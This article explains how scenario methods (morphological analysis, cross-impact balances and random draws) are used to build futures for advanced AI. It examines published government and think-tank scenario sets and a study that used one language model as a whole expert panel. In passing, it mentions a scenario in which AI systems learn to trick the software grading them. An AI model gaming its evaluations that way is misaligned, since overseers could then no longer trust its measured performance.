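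The bottom row implies that the United States and China have a binding agreement on AI in every surviving future where people still do an essential share of AI research. Nobody in the group argued for this link. It arose because the factor has only two states, so ruling out rivalry in those futures left only agreement. Ritchey's software requires an extra state, such as "none of the above", when a state has no compatible partner at all in some other factor. Here one partner remained, so the software would not have flagged a problem. Adding a third state, "competition without escalation", means that agreement is no longer the only option. The box then grows to 24 configurations, of which 15 survive the same two exclusions.

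The exclusion of rivalry is also open to dispute, because governments could race years in advance if they expect AI to automate research eventually. This one plausible-sounding judgement about a pair deletes the row containing the Government Office for Science's "Open Frontier" scenario, a future that a government now plans for. In that scenario, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and slows AI progress.

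Nine scenarios are still too many for most audiences, so the last step is to group them, usually by putting together those that call for the same decisions. The grouping depends on who is doing it. An official who worries about misuse would separate the three futures with open-weight models at the frontier from the other six. A diplomat would also end up with groups of three and six, but she would separate the futures with rivalry from those with agreements.

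### The first British scenarios: from 32 to 5

The Government Office for Science developed the British government's first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, with input from more than 70 experts. Officials listed 27 uncertainties, merged them into five (capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics), and gave each two extreme outcomes. This makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations, almost few enough to check by hand. After testing every outcome against every other, officials had a shortlist of 13, and experts voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting.

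Five two-state factors make 40 pairs of states but only 32 combinations, so checking pairs saved the officials no work. It could still have left a record of why they discarded each combination. The Office's account of its method gives the number of combinations at each stage, but not which 19 it discarded or why. Readers therefore can't tell whether a discarded combination contradicted itself or just seemed far-fetched to the officials.

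Merging 27 uncertainties into five also combined things that can vary independently. At the high end of "use", AI is part of daily life, companies disclose where they use it, and the public feels positive about it. In the scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", businesses deploy AI widely but the public turns against it, which fits neither end. The Office had intended the two extremes only as a temporary simplification, and in the finished set it scored this scenario 3 out of 5 for use. When it revised the method for 2026, it responded to peer reviewers' comments by making labour displacement a separate factor, because the old factor had mixed up how widely people use AI with AI's effect on jobs.

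The Office deliberately left out benign futures. It wanted scenarios for testing policies, so it assumed no new action by the British government, and most of its experts thought things would not go well without any. It also said that a better future is plausible. The choice particularly affected global cooperation, which scores 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 on a five-point scale in the published scenarios, although half of the original 32 combinations had high cooperation. The 2026 set partly fills this gap with "Augmented Growth", in which allies agree on shared safety standards. The Office added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

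### 512 configurations and four published rules

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published its scenarios in 2025 along with its exclusion rules, so outsiders can check the rules. It began with 25 candidate factors that could each plausibly change a major policy or investment decision, though its tables name only 22. It kept nine that it judged to be as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend mostly on how autonomous AI systems become.

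Each of the nine questions has a definition and a yes-or-no answer. They cover economically useful AI agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, a scalable alignment method (one that keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge their work), a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner, powerful open-weight models, escalating US–China rivalry and a multilateral safety agreement. The possible answers give 2⁹ = 512 configurations, and the Centre published four rules for discarding some of them.

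| What the rule removes, as printed | The Centre's reason |
|---|---|
| Escalating rivalry without automated AI research | Governments are unlikely to race unless AI is accelerating its own development |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead without a multilateral agreement | The two leads can't both hold while companies are in charge of development |
| No automated AI research and no scalable alignment method | Alignment is a less critical concern if AI stays less capable |
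| Powerful open-weight models without sufficient guardrails | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policymakers |

The rules on rivalry and alignment both involve automated research, and together they leave 5 of the 8 combinations of those three factors. The front-runner rule leaves 7 of 8, and the open-weights rule 3 of 4. No rule touches useful agents, which keep both their states. So

5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210

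configurations survive.

The front-runner rule shows a limit of judging pairs. By the Centre's definitions, a front-runner is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow lead means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Both can be true if the front-runner is an international consortium, so the Centre forbids them only when there is no multilateral agreement. This contradiction depends on three conditions, so a grid of pairs can't record it. The Centre's explanation of the rule also contradicts its own table by describing the narrow lead as at least a year, and only the table's definition produces a contradiction. Read literally, the rule also removes any future without a multilateral agreement in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, because the American lead would then be under a year. The Centre may have wanted to keep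 that future.

The open-weights rule seems to remove the wrong case. The Centre wanted to examine futures in which people misuse powerful open-weight models, so it dropped the combination of such models without large-scale misuse. It did this for relevance and to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because the combination is unlikely. However, the accompanying notation pairs powerful open-weight models = 1 with guardrails against misuse = 0, where 0 means that the guardrails are not sufficient to prevent large-scale misuse. The rule as written therefore removes the futures the Centre wanted to examine.

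The published stories match the explanation. In "Decentralised Mayhem", one of the endings in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a research collective strips the safeguards from a downloadable model and a wave of automated hacking follows, so the zero is probably a mistake for a one. Correcting it doesn't change the count, because either version removes one of the four combinations of the two factors. The factor's definition also fits the rule poorly, because it covers guardrails in closed models and biological design tools but doesn't mention safeguards in models that anyone can download and alter.

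The alignment rule also has an odd result. If alignment matters less without automated research, it would be natural to merge the two alignment states in those futures. The rule instead deletes those in which no alignment method exists. In every remaining future without automated research, somebody knows how to align systems too advanced for humans to judge. The Centre's "Plateau" scenario looks more like one of the deleted futures, because progress stalls and companies struggle with AI systems that learn to trick the software grading them.

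According to the Centre's reasons, only the rules on rivalry and front-runners concern what could happen. Those two rules alone would leave 336 configurations. The Centre removed 126 of these because it found them less useful, which in Ritchey's terms is closer to a normative exclusion than an empirical one. It labelled the open-weights exclusion plainly, as Ritchey recommends.

A strict group would still question some of the 210 remaining configurations. In 48, the United States and China sign a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI while each runs a huge national project to beat the other to it. In 84, AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do ordinary office tasks of more than five steps. At least one of these oddities appears in 108 configurations, just over half. A good writer might make sense of a few, perhaps by having the agreement collapse halfway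 through the story. But the team used the published rules for only part of the selection and relied on its own judgement for the rest.

The team then moved from single factors to types of world. It asked which worlds policymakers most needed to see, such as a race between the US and China with automated research, a slim American lead and no treaty. If changing another factor, say open-weight models, didn't change what such a world meant for decisions, the team merged the variants. It had no fixed target but expected that readers could take in about ten storylines at most, and it ended up with ten.

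The drafting that followed was close to narrative elicitation. The team wrote year by year, and scenarios that began alike shared the same text until an event separated them. The team consulted 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland from the *AI 2027* team, and their comments changed the set. For example, the first draft assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, and the final version adds an ending in which several powers settle into a long stand-off. The finished study has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The team had set aside a Chinese move against Taiwan as a cause that acts through other factors, but it came back during the writing as the invasion that drives the "Hot War" ending.

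Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) plot the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development, to help orient readers. They caution that the axes are imprecise and the positions approximate. The Centre chose GMA partly because it can handle more than two dimensions, but most readers will first see the result as a two-axis chart.

### Fifteen million configurations and a survey

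In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) built a box with 15,116,544 configurations, which would take nearly 29 years to review at a minute each. Its 14 factors cover technical change, the social setting (including races between developers) and measures of control. Four factors have four states and ten have three. They report 47 states in the text, but the factor sizes and the results table both add up to 46. With 46 states, there are 981 pairs of states from different factors, which a group could review in about 16 hours at the same rate.

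Kilian and colleagues surveyed people from AI companies, universities, defence, intelligence and the AI safety community about one state at a time, rather than asking them to judge the pairs. They received 42 sets of ratings for impact and 79 for likelihood. Some participants objected that the factors overlapped and depended on one another, so the researchers told them to rate each state independently. The survey drew on many more people than a GMA workshop normally does. Newcomers to AI safety gave scattered, extreme ratings, while experienced respondents stayed closer to the average.

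The researchers scored each pair of states by averaging the two states' ratings. Artificial general intelligence had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair got 0.53, even though the chance of both occurring can't exceed the chance of either one. They describe a cross-consistency assessment that removed logically inconsistent pairs, but their example is a state paired with itself. Removing duplicates doesn't establish whether two different states can coexist, and no respondent had answered that question.

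In their figures, an arms race has a likelihood of 0.67, strong international governance 0.43 and weak international governance 0.44. Averaging gives almost the same score to an arms race under strong governance (0.55) and under weak governance (0.555). Almost anyone at a workshop would have said that an arms race fits better with weak governance, and a strict group might have ruled out pairing it with strong governance.

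The researchers also calculated correlations and reported, for instance, that a fast takeoff correlates negatively with a timeline of more than 40 years. That agrees with common sense, but a correlation between ratings measures whether scores rise and fall together, not whether two states are compatible. Two states that respondents consider unlikely for unrelated reasons could correlate strongly and still be incompatible. Kilian and colleagues also report using 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, which is puzzling because only 981 exist. Even a 47th state would raise the total to 1,024 at most.

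They then grouped the pairs with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The user chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm places that many centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Kilian and colleagues used four groups and assigned each state to one of them. The data points were averaged scores, so the algorithm grouped pairs that respondents had rated similarly. Ritchey's method instead puts states in the same scenario because a group of people has judged that they can coexist.

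The four resulting futures run roughly from low impact to high. In "Balancing Act", nations turn inward and advanced AI takes more than 40 years. In "Accelerating Change", a few technology giants take over one industry after another. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", AI emerges from a web of connected agents. In "Emergence", a fast takeoff happens in an Asian state during an arms race. The Asian setting may result from the impact scores, since respondents gave development in the Asia-Pacific region 0.66 and development in the United States or Europe 0.20. A procedure that groups similar scores would tend to put Asia alongside fast takeoff (0.88) and arms race (0.86). No respondent had said that a fast takeoff was more plausible in Asia, and respondents rated development in the US or Europe as more likely (0.78 against 0.54).

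Kilian and colleagues see some of the unexpected mixtures as an advantage, because other scenario sets rarely include them. In "Accelerating Change", for example, safety standards and governance improve although the geopolitical climate is poor. Ritchey also wants analysts to stay open to combinations that look weird at first, but his procedure requires someone to defend them. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", capable AI is spread across many systems, while monopolies dominate the field. These conditions could fit together if a few companies owned the networks on which everyone else's agents run. A group working through the 981 pairs would have had to decide whether it believed that and record its reasons.

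## Cross-impact balances: finding combinations that support themselves

General morphological analysis (GMA) removes futures that can't exist, but a possible future can still fall apart quickly. In one configuration of the four-factor example, AI systems do nearly all AI research, one company is far ahead, the United States and China have a binding agreement, and open-weight models lag the frontier. GMA keeps it because no two of its states contradict each other. But if automated research makes each government more afraid of the other, the agreement needs support that nothing else in the configuration provides.

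Cross-impact balances (CIB) is a method for finding configurations that support themselves. Experts score how strongly each state of a factor pushes every other factor towards each of its states, and a program keeps the configurations in which every factor is in the state the others push it towards most strongly. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, now at the University of Stuttgart, developed the method in 2001. Critics of earlier cross-impact methods had objected to feeding rough expert judgements into elaborate calculations, so his method uses only addition and comparison.

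### How the scoring works

The experts consider each pair of factors in both directions, because rivalry may affect automation differently than automation affects rivalry. For each state of the first factor and each state of the second, they enter a whole number for how the first affects the second, usually between −3 (strongly hinders) and +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no direct influence. As in GMA, they judge only direct links.

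Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out what happens next. Let C_ij(k, l) be the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j. In a configuration z, factor i has the state z_i. The impact score of state l of factor j is then

θ_j(l) = Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l)

On paper, the analyst highlights the rows of the matrix that belong to the states in the configuration and adds up each column. The configuration is CIB-consistent if, for every factor j and every state l,

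θ_j(z_j) ≥ θ_j(l)

so no factor has a state that the others favour more than the one it is in. Ties count as consistent. A factor's consistency value is the score of its present state minus the highest score among its other states. The consistency value of the whole configuration is the lowest of these, and a negative value means that the others are pushing at least one factor out of its state.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates the method with five people who each agree with a statement, disagree with it or are indifferent, which allows 3⁵ = 243 configurations. The people influence each other's views. For example, Ray tends to take the opposite view to Max, and Max listens to Tom but more to Nancy. Suppose Tom is indifferent, Ray and Helen agree, and Nancy and Max disagree. Helen's agreement gives Nancy +2 towards agreeing and Max's disagreement gives her −1, so "agree" scores +1 and "disagree" scores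 −1. Nancy's consistency value is the score of her assumed view minus the highest score among the alternatives. It is −2, and the configuration fails because the value is negative.

Only two of the 243 combinations pass. In one, everybody is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree and the rest disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other, so the method picks up indirect connections that nobody entered. The combination in which everybody is indifferent passes only because of ties. When Tom and Nancy are indifferent, for example, nothing pushes Max in any direction, so he could hold any view.

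ITAS, a technology-assessment institute in Karlsruhe, compares the rule to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The factors in a CIB matrix aren't players, though, so a combination can satisfy the rule even if nobody wants it.

### Scoring the four-factor example

The example needs only seven influences. The scores are illustrative, and a group of experts might well choose others.

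| Influence | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research on a clear front-runner | +1 | The first company to automate can pull ahead |
| Automated research on escalating rivalry | +2 | Each government fears that the other's lead will become permanent |
| Clear front-runner on escalating rivalry | −1 | A country far behind has less hope of winning a race |
| Clear front-runner on open models matching the frontier | −2 | The leader's models are better than any that others can obtain |
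| Escalating rivalry on automated research | +2 | Governments pay for it and remove obstacles |
| Escalating rivalry on open models matching the frontier | −1 | Governments restrict the release of strong models |
| Open models matching the frontier on a clear front-runner | −2 | Nobody is far ahead if anyone can download an equal model |

Opposite states have opposite signs. Automated research gives rivalry +2, so it gives agreement −2. Research that people still do gives rivalry −2 and agreement +2. All other influences are zero.

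For the configuration with automation, a front-runner, an agreement and lagging open models, the sums are as follows.

| Present state | Pushes on it | Score | Score of the other state | Consistency value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Agreement −2 | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Clear front-runner | Automation +1, lagging open models +2 | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| Binding agreement | Automation −2, front-runner +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
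| Open models lag | Front-runner +2, agreement −1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The agreement pushes against automation and automation pushes against the agreement, so the configuration fails with a consistency value of −4.

A little algebra shows which configurations pass. Let a, f, r and o stand for automation, front-runner, rivalry and open models at the frontier. Each equals +1 if that state holds and −1 if the opposite does. The scores of the four named states are

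- automated research: 2r
- clear front-runner: a − 2o
- escalating rivalry: 2a − f
- open models match: −2f − r

A state's opposite always has the negative of its score, so a configuration passes when each variable has the same sign as its score. Research automation must therefore have the same sign as rivalry, so a = r. Rivalry's score also has the same sign as automation, because automation's impact of 2 outweighs the front-runner's 1. The 2s in the other two rows likewise pair a front-runner with lagging open models and a close race with matching ones, so f = −o. These two conditions leave 2 × 2 = 4 of the 16 configurations.

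| AI research | US–China relations | Race at the frontier | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Rivalry | Front-runner | Lag |
| Automated | Rivalry | Close race | Match |
| Not automated | Agreement | Front-runner | Lag |
| Not automated | Agreement | Close race | Match |

All four have a consistency value of 2 and were among the nine that remained after GMA. Of the five that CIB drops, three combine automated research with an agreement, and the other two combine a close race with lagging open models.

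These five dropped combinations are still possible. A planner who wants automated research under a treaty learns from the matrix that somebody has to keep pushing for it, and the negative values show her where. She would be wrong to delete this combination from her list of futures, because governments sometimes keep pushing.

### Where an unstable configuration goes

When a configuration fails, the analyst can move each badly placed factor to its highest-scoring state and check again. Weimer-Jehle calls this succession. In the example of the five acquaintances, repeating succession five times leads from the failed configuration to the one in which Nancy and Max agree and the others disagree.

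In the four-factor example, succession starting from automation with a treaty never settles. In the first round, research becomes non-automated because the treaty was hindering automation, and relations turn to rivalry because automation was promoting it. In the second round, each factor reacts to the other's new state and both switch back, completing a cycle of two rounds. The same happens to all twelve inconsistent configurations, which form six such cycles.

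Weimer-Jehle describes other updating rules. The analyst can let factors move only one step at a time along their scale, or change only the factor with the worst consistency value. The analyst can also rank the factors from fast to slow and always change the first inconsistent one. The same configurations are consistent under every rule, but the cycles and paths differ.

If only the worst-placed factor changes, research changes first in the example, because its value is −4 and the agreement's is −2. Automation then ends and the agreement holds. If the analyst has ranked diplomacy as faster than research, the agreement collapses instead and automation continues under rivalry. Even when the worst-placed factor always changes first, the result depends on the race. With a close race and open models at the frontier, the agreement has a value of −6 and research −4, so the agreement collapses.

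Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, interprets the rules as styles of policy, from a radical attempt to fix everything at once to solving one problem at a time. None of the rules is based on evidence about how fast governments or laboratories react. The path on which automation disappears also assumes that companies and governments would give up a working technology, but they might refuse or be unable to enforce the decision.

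Some analysts also count how many starting configurations lead to each consistent one, a number Weimer-Jehle calls its weight. When all factors move together, each of the four consistent configurations in the example has a weight of 1, because it is reached only from itself. When only the worst-placed factor moves, with tied factors moving together, the weights are 5, 3, 3 and 5 in the order of the table above. A higher weight doesn't necessarily mean a configuration is more likely, because the weights depend on the updating rule as much as on the experts' judgements.

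### Fixing a factor to represent a policy

To model a policy, the analyst fixes one factor in a chosen state, regardless of how the other factors influence it. The fixed factor still influences the others, which must be consistent with it.

If the United States and China in the example keep their agreement whatever else happens, research moves away from automation. Two configurations remain, both with an agreement and no automated research. They were among the original four, so holding the agreement fixed removes the futures with automation and adds no new ones.

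To get automated research under a treaty, the planner can hold research in place as well, for instance through a jointly funded programme between the two governments. She could also change the treaty's content. If it permits automated research under inspection, the experts might score its effect on automation as 0 instead of −2. With the treaty held in place, the two states of research would then tie, and automated research would become consistent. If nobody holds the treaty in place, the combination would still be inconsistent, because automation pushes the governments towards rivalry.

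Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, works through a larger case about water supply. He first computes the consistent configurations without any intervention, then changes the matrix for each of two interventions and recomputes them. He also builds surprises, such as a global economic crisis, into a matrix. A planner still has to decide which configuration to aim for, since one that needs constant effort may be the most worthwhile.

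### How far one judgement can change the result

The list of four looks like a finding about AI, but small changes to the scores alter it.

Suppose the experts decide that a front-runner reduces rivalry more than automation increases it, and swap the two scores so that automation gives rivalry +1 and a front-runner gives it −2. Only two configurations then remain: automated research under rivalry with a close race and matching open models, and the one with all four reversed.

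Under the rule about opposite signs, "a front-runner holds open models back" also implied "a close race brings open models up to the frontier", which nobody had argued for. If the experts set the second influence to zero, the configuration with automation, rivalry, a close race and matching open models is no longer consistent, and three remain. Weimer-Jehle proves that under full mirror symmetry the opposite of every consistent configuration is also consistent, so the four in the example had to come in pairs. The rule saves a great deal of work, but an analyst who uses it should check whether she believes each mirrored claim.

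Changing the sign of one influence removes all four. Automated research might, for example, frighten governments into a treaty, making its influence on rivalry −2. Rivalry still promotes automation, but automation now promotes agreement, agreement stops automation, and without automation the governments return to rivalry. No configuration is consistent, and under simultaneous updating research and relations repeat after four rounds. A world that alternates between alarm and complacency is plausible, but it would not appear in a list of consistent configurations. According to Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, critics of methods like this one have objected that consistency criteria can admit very few scenarios or none.

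An expert who scores one influence +2 and another +1 means that the first is stronger, not necessarily twice as strong, but the method adds the scores as if it were. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld, 2026) acknowledges this problem and describes consistent configurations as the product of a particular panel's judgement, not as empirical estimates. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't affect which configurations are consistent, but stretching the scale unevenly can.

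Analysts can test how fragile a result is. When experts disagree, analysts can compute the consistent configurations separately for each expert's matrix and compare the lists. They can also include configurations that miss consistency by a single point, as Weimer-Jehle does with an oil-price matrix that has only three fully consistent configurations.

Like GMA, CIB cannot easily express rules that depend on three conditions at once, such as the Centre for Future Generations' rule on front-runners. Weimer-Jehle proves that a CIB matrix can represent any such rule, but the analyst may have to add auxiliary factors, which makes the matrix larger.

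### The workload and the time dimension

CIB needs twice as many judgements as GMA because the experts score each pair of states in both directions. The four-factor example therefore needs 48 scores, though seven judgements and the rule about opposite signs were enough to fill them in. Fifteen factors with three states each have 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs with 9 scores each, for a total of 1,890 judgements. At one minute per judgement, a panel would need 31.5 hours, without breaks or discussion.

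The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of ten interacting global systems, each with three to five states. Global governance, for example, can range from minimal engagement between countries to "thick" governance. The analysts must supply between 810 and 2,250 scores, and a free program called ScenarioWizard will then test every combination of states, of which there are between 59,049 and about 9.8 million.

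Standard CIB doesn't give dates or an order of events. Several extensions try to add them, and Zhao compares three. In dynamic CIB, experts solve a matrix for the first period, check whether any factor has crossed a threshold, and write a new matrix for the next period if one has. This produces a tree of possible futures, but the experts can't know in advance how many matrices they will have to write. A second version chooses each next state partly by chance and treats the path as a Markov chain, in which the next configuration depends only on the present one.

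Zhao proposes writing all the matrices at the start, one for each period, then taking the consistent configuration with the highest weight from each and joining them into a chain. Zhao concedes that if a matrix is symmetric, the best and worst futures can have equal weight, so the chain may jump between them from one period to the next. The four-factor example has this problem when only the worst-placed factor moves, because its two configurations with a weight of 5 are opposites.

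Ross and his co-authors argue that the order in which factors change during simultaneous updating is an artefact, because the procedure moves every factor at the same speed. A step in the model also doesn't correspond to a month or a year without outside evidence. Ross describes dynamic CIB, when used honestly, as "structured expert judgement stepped through time", and rejects its use as a validated model of how a society adjusts. In *Polyscene* (2026), by contrast, scenarios are sequences of events that actors cause, together with the states that follow.

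### A language model as the expert panel

The 1,890 judgements come from a real project on Germany's energy transition up to 2050. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play the whole expert panel, so no human expert supplied any judgements.

The model first simulated five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. They were instructed to be critical and not to converge too quickly, but to agree on one answer for each item and give reasons. They chose 15 factors, such as policy stringency and the role of hydrogen, and gave each three states. They then filled in the matrix with scores from −3 to +3, each with a confidence code from 1 to 5. They also agreed on a starting point for 2025 and a list of forbidden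 combinations. A few factors could change by chance between periods.

A program then simulated 10,000 paths in five-year steps from 2025 to 2050. For each path, it drew the scores at random around the agreed values. The standard deviation was 0.2 where the panel was most confident and 1.5 where the panel was least confident, and it increased for later periods. The program also added random shocks to test whether the results still held.

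Next, the same model played ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions, consumers and environmental groups. They narrowed the paths to four, weighed them against criteria such as feasibility and fairness, and chose one. Then three simulated modelling experts turned the chosen path into numbers that energy models can use, such as a carbon price. A critic can look up the argument behind any score in the transcripts, which total more than 250,000 words. This is rarely possible with a human workshop. Ross and Ross say the approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months.

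In the path that the stakeholders chose, Germany reaches a net-zero-aligned outcome with little hydrogen. Policy stays moderately strict until 2040 and tightens in 2045, and public acceptance falls in the last period. Both changes came from random transitions that the panel had allowed for those two factors, not from the influence of other factors. A reader of the finished story could easily assume that something in it caused them. Reaching net zero isn't much of a finding either, because the stakeholders had instructions to prefer paths that reach it and to justify any exception.

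In later work, Ross and colleagues identified five consistent configurations of the matrix: two locked into fossil fuels, two intermediate and one aligned with net zero. The configurations in each pair differ in only one factor, so in effect there are three futures. There may be other consistent configurations, because the matrix allows 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 in total, which Ross treats as too many to enumerate in his application.

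Ross and colleagues also estimate how hard it would be to push the system from one consistent configuration to another. Moving from the net-zero configuration to an intermediate one has an effort score of 4.22, and the reverse move scores 4.82, about 14% more. In Ross's own simulations, 2.8% of paths ended in high emissions when he drew the matrix at random in each period, and the share was at or near zero in most of his other runs. He attributes the fact that so few paths ended in high emissions to the paths' shared starting point and to a matrix that favours the transition.

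Ross and Ross acknowledge that a configuration that passes the CIB test may still make an incoherent story, and that the results depend on the instructions and on the panel's choices at every stage. They recommend that a human facilitator or expert step in where closer control is needed.

The larger gap is that Ross and Ross did not compare the simulated panel with a human one, so nobody knows whether real energy experts would have produced a similar matrix. The five simulated experts also came from one model, so their arguments don't amount to five independent opinions. If the model wrongly believes that a factor matters little, all five probably share the error. Adding random noise to the agreed scores won't reveal this error, because the noise is centred on those scores. Ross and Ross mention a "council" of different AI models as an alternative, which might help if the models don't share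 blind spots.

Language models can also take a smaller role. *Key learnings from an AI-based approach for scenario narratives* used CIB to produce five consistent futures for Europe in 2050, then used AI to help write the storylines. It is much easier for a person to check a storyline against its configuration than to check 1,890 scores.

### CIB and advanced AI

There appears to be no published CIB study of advanced AI. Weimer-Jehle's list of fields for the method includes information technology, politics, and risk and security, but not AI. People in AI governance have known about this family of methods for some time. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) encourages companies trying to build artificial general intelligence to use cross-impact analysis before especially important decisions, such as deploying a new model. It also reports theoretical arguments that the technique is accurate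 but no empirical studies of its accuracy, and calls it very complicated and time-consuming.

The nearest existing work is the morphological study by Özcan and colleagues. A CIB version of its nine yes-or-no factors would need 9 × 8 × 4 = 288 scores, or 72 if opposite states had opposite signs. A panel could supply these in a day or two. The CIB analysis would test the 48 surviving configurations that combine a binding US–China agreement with an all-out race. Experts would have to score the effect of the agreement on the race and of the race on the agreement. If both scores were strongly negative, most of the 48 would probably fail, and any that passed would show which other factors allowed the agreement and the race to coexist.

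## Random draws as starting points for stories

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances both give a planner a list of configurations to choose from, and she will tend to pick the ones that already seem sensible. A random draw removes that choice. She lists possible developments, randomly selects which of them happen, and writes a story that fits the result, however odd it looks. The drawn configuration or list of events is her random seed.

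### The "Generate Future" button

In June 2020, a year before he wrote "What 2026 looks like", Daniel Kokotajlo published *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a list of more than forty developments that might happen before advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) and would matter for AI safety or policy. He compiled it by brainstorming, asking around and reading lists such as Wikipedia's page on emerging technologies. The entries range from cheaper chips to a Snowden-style leak from an AI company, and he kept doubtful ones in.

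Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal built a button to go with the list. For each entry, the user types the probability, from 0 to 1, that it happens in a strategically relevant way before advanced AGI. The button then draws each entry independently, so one marked 0.3 comes up in about 30% of clicks. Users can also load Kokotajlo's own numbers, which took him a few seconds each.

Kokotajlo gave two reasons for leaving the choice to chance. First, people usually imagine a detailed future by starting from one striking feature, such as an AI takeover, and adding details that suit it. They then invent a past that justifies the ending, whereas real events run forwards. Second, he worried that "the brain is not good at simulating randomness". Someone who writes down imaginary coin tosses usually switches between heads and tails too often. He doubted that he could pick events from his own list as often as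 his probabilities implied.

The second problem gets worse as the list gets longer. A writer who considers forty unlikely developments one at a time may leave them all out, although a few will probably happen. Month-by-month stories tend to come out too calm in much the same way.

Free-form storytelling can deal with the first problem. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that most stories are written backwards, and he wrote his own forwards, one year at a time. But he still chose each year's events himself, so he had no protection against the second problem.

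### The future he drew

The basic button draws everything that happens before AGI at once, with no dates. Kokotajlo preferred a repeated version, in which the user enters probabilities for the next five years only, clicks, and treats the result as history. She then revises every probability accordingly and clicks again for the following five years. A separate draw decides when AGI arrives.

He wrote one future this way. The first click gave him six developments for 2020–2025, and he had to connect them.

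| Drawn for 2020–2025 | What he made of it |
|---|---|
| Dramatically improved computing hardware | New chip designs make computing for AI much cheaper |
| Prediction tools | AI forecasting systems start to transform politics, war and project management |
| A shift in favour of counterespionage | The same systems learn what normal network traffic looks like and spot intruders |
| Credible commitment mechanisms | Companies make deals through contracts that software enforces |
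| Deterioration of collective epistemology (a society's ability to work out what is true) | Clickbait and government propaganda displace ordinary news |
| Automation of human labour | Tesla finishes its self-driving software in 2021, and by 2025 ten million Americans have lost driving jobs |

Next he rolled dice for the year AGI would arrive and got 2029. He adjusted his probabilities and drew again, getting nine developments for 2025–2030. Better hardware, prediction tools and counterespionage were repeats. The others included research automation, tools for understanding what AI systems are doing, and the consolidation of chip manufacturing into a few companies.

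The draws led him to a plot he might not have thought of otherwise. So few companies make the chips, and secrets have become so hard to steal, that only three companies have a chance of building AGI, and they learn almost nothing from one another. One of them builds it four months before its nearest rival. He stopped the story in 2030, during a struggle for control, because he didn't know how it would end.

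The method didn't completely remove the habit he wanted to avoid. He knew about 2029 when he set the probabilities for the second period, so he wrote that half of the story towards a known ending, even though the dice had chosen it. A rolled date can also anchor the writer's later estimates.

### How the drawn future compares with events

The hardware draw came true. Kokotajlo had defined it as progress at least as fast as Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The research group Epoch AI (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years.

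Prediction tools arrived late and were weaker than the entry on his list, which called for tools "dramatically better" at predicting some important aspect of the world. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were probably only as good as superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on the ForecastBench test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

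He was most wrong about driving jobs. Waymo's driverless service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone that month, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs* counts 455,700 jobs in those occupations in 2025, including ride-hailing, and projects 9% growth by 2035. The national figures in O*NET OnLine's *Oregon Employment Trends* show another 2,235,100 heavy-truck drivers in 2024, also with growth projected. If all those jobs had vanished, the loss would have been about 2.7 million. Bus and delivery drivers would add to that, but ten million was far too high.

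The other three draws are hard to score. Kokotajlo admitted that his list had ambiguous criteria for deciding whether something had happened, and "a shift in favour of counterespionage" could mean many things. He is still unsure about collective epistemology. He told Collier that he couldn't tell whether the effect of AI propaganda was as large as he once feared or close to nothing, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

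The story's most important omission is language models, which have almost no role in it, although they turned out to be the main AI development of the period. Kokotajlo's list had an entry for AI that understands human language well, and its description mentioned software that completes code, but by chance neither random draw selected it.

### The same author, a year later

Kokotajlo's free-form 2021 story centred on language models and came much closer to what happened than the drawn one. Both stories were wrong about self-driving cars. Kokotajlo told Collier that the 2021 story had none, while the drawn one put them on the roads in 2023 and had them wipe out an occupation soon afterwards. Both stories also included a badly damaged information environment. It came from a draw in one and from Kokotajlo's own reasoning in the other, so he might have included it in any story he wrote.

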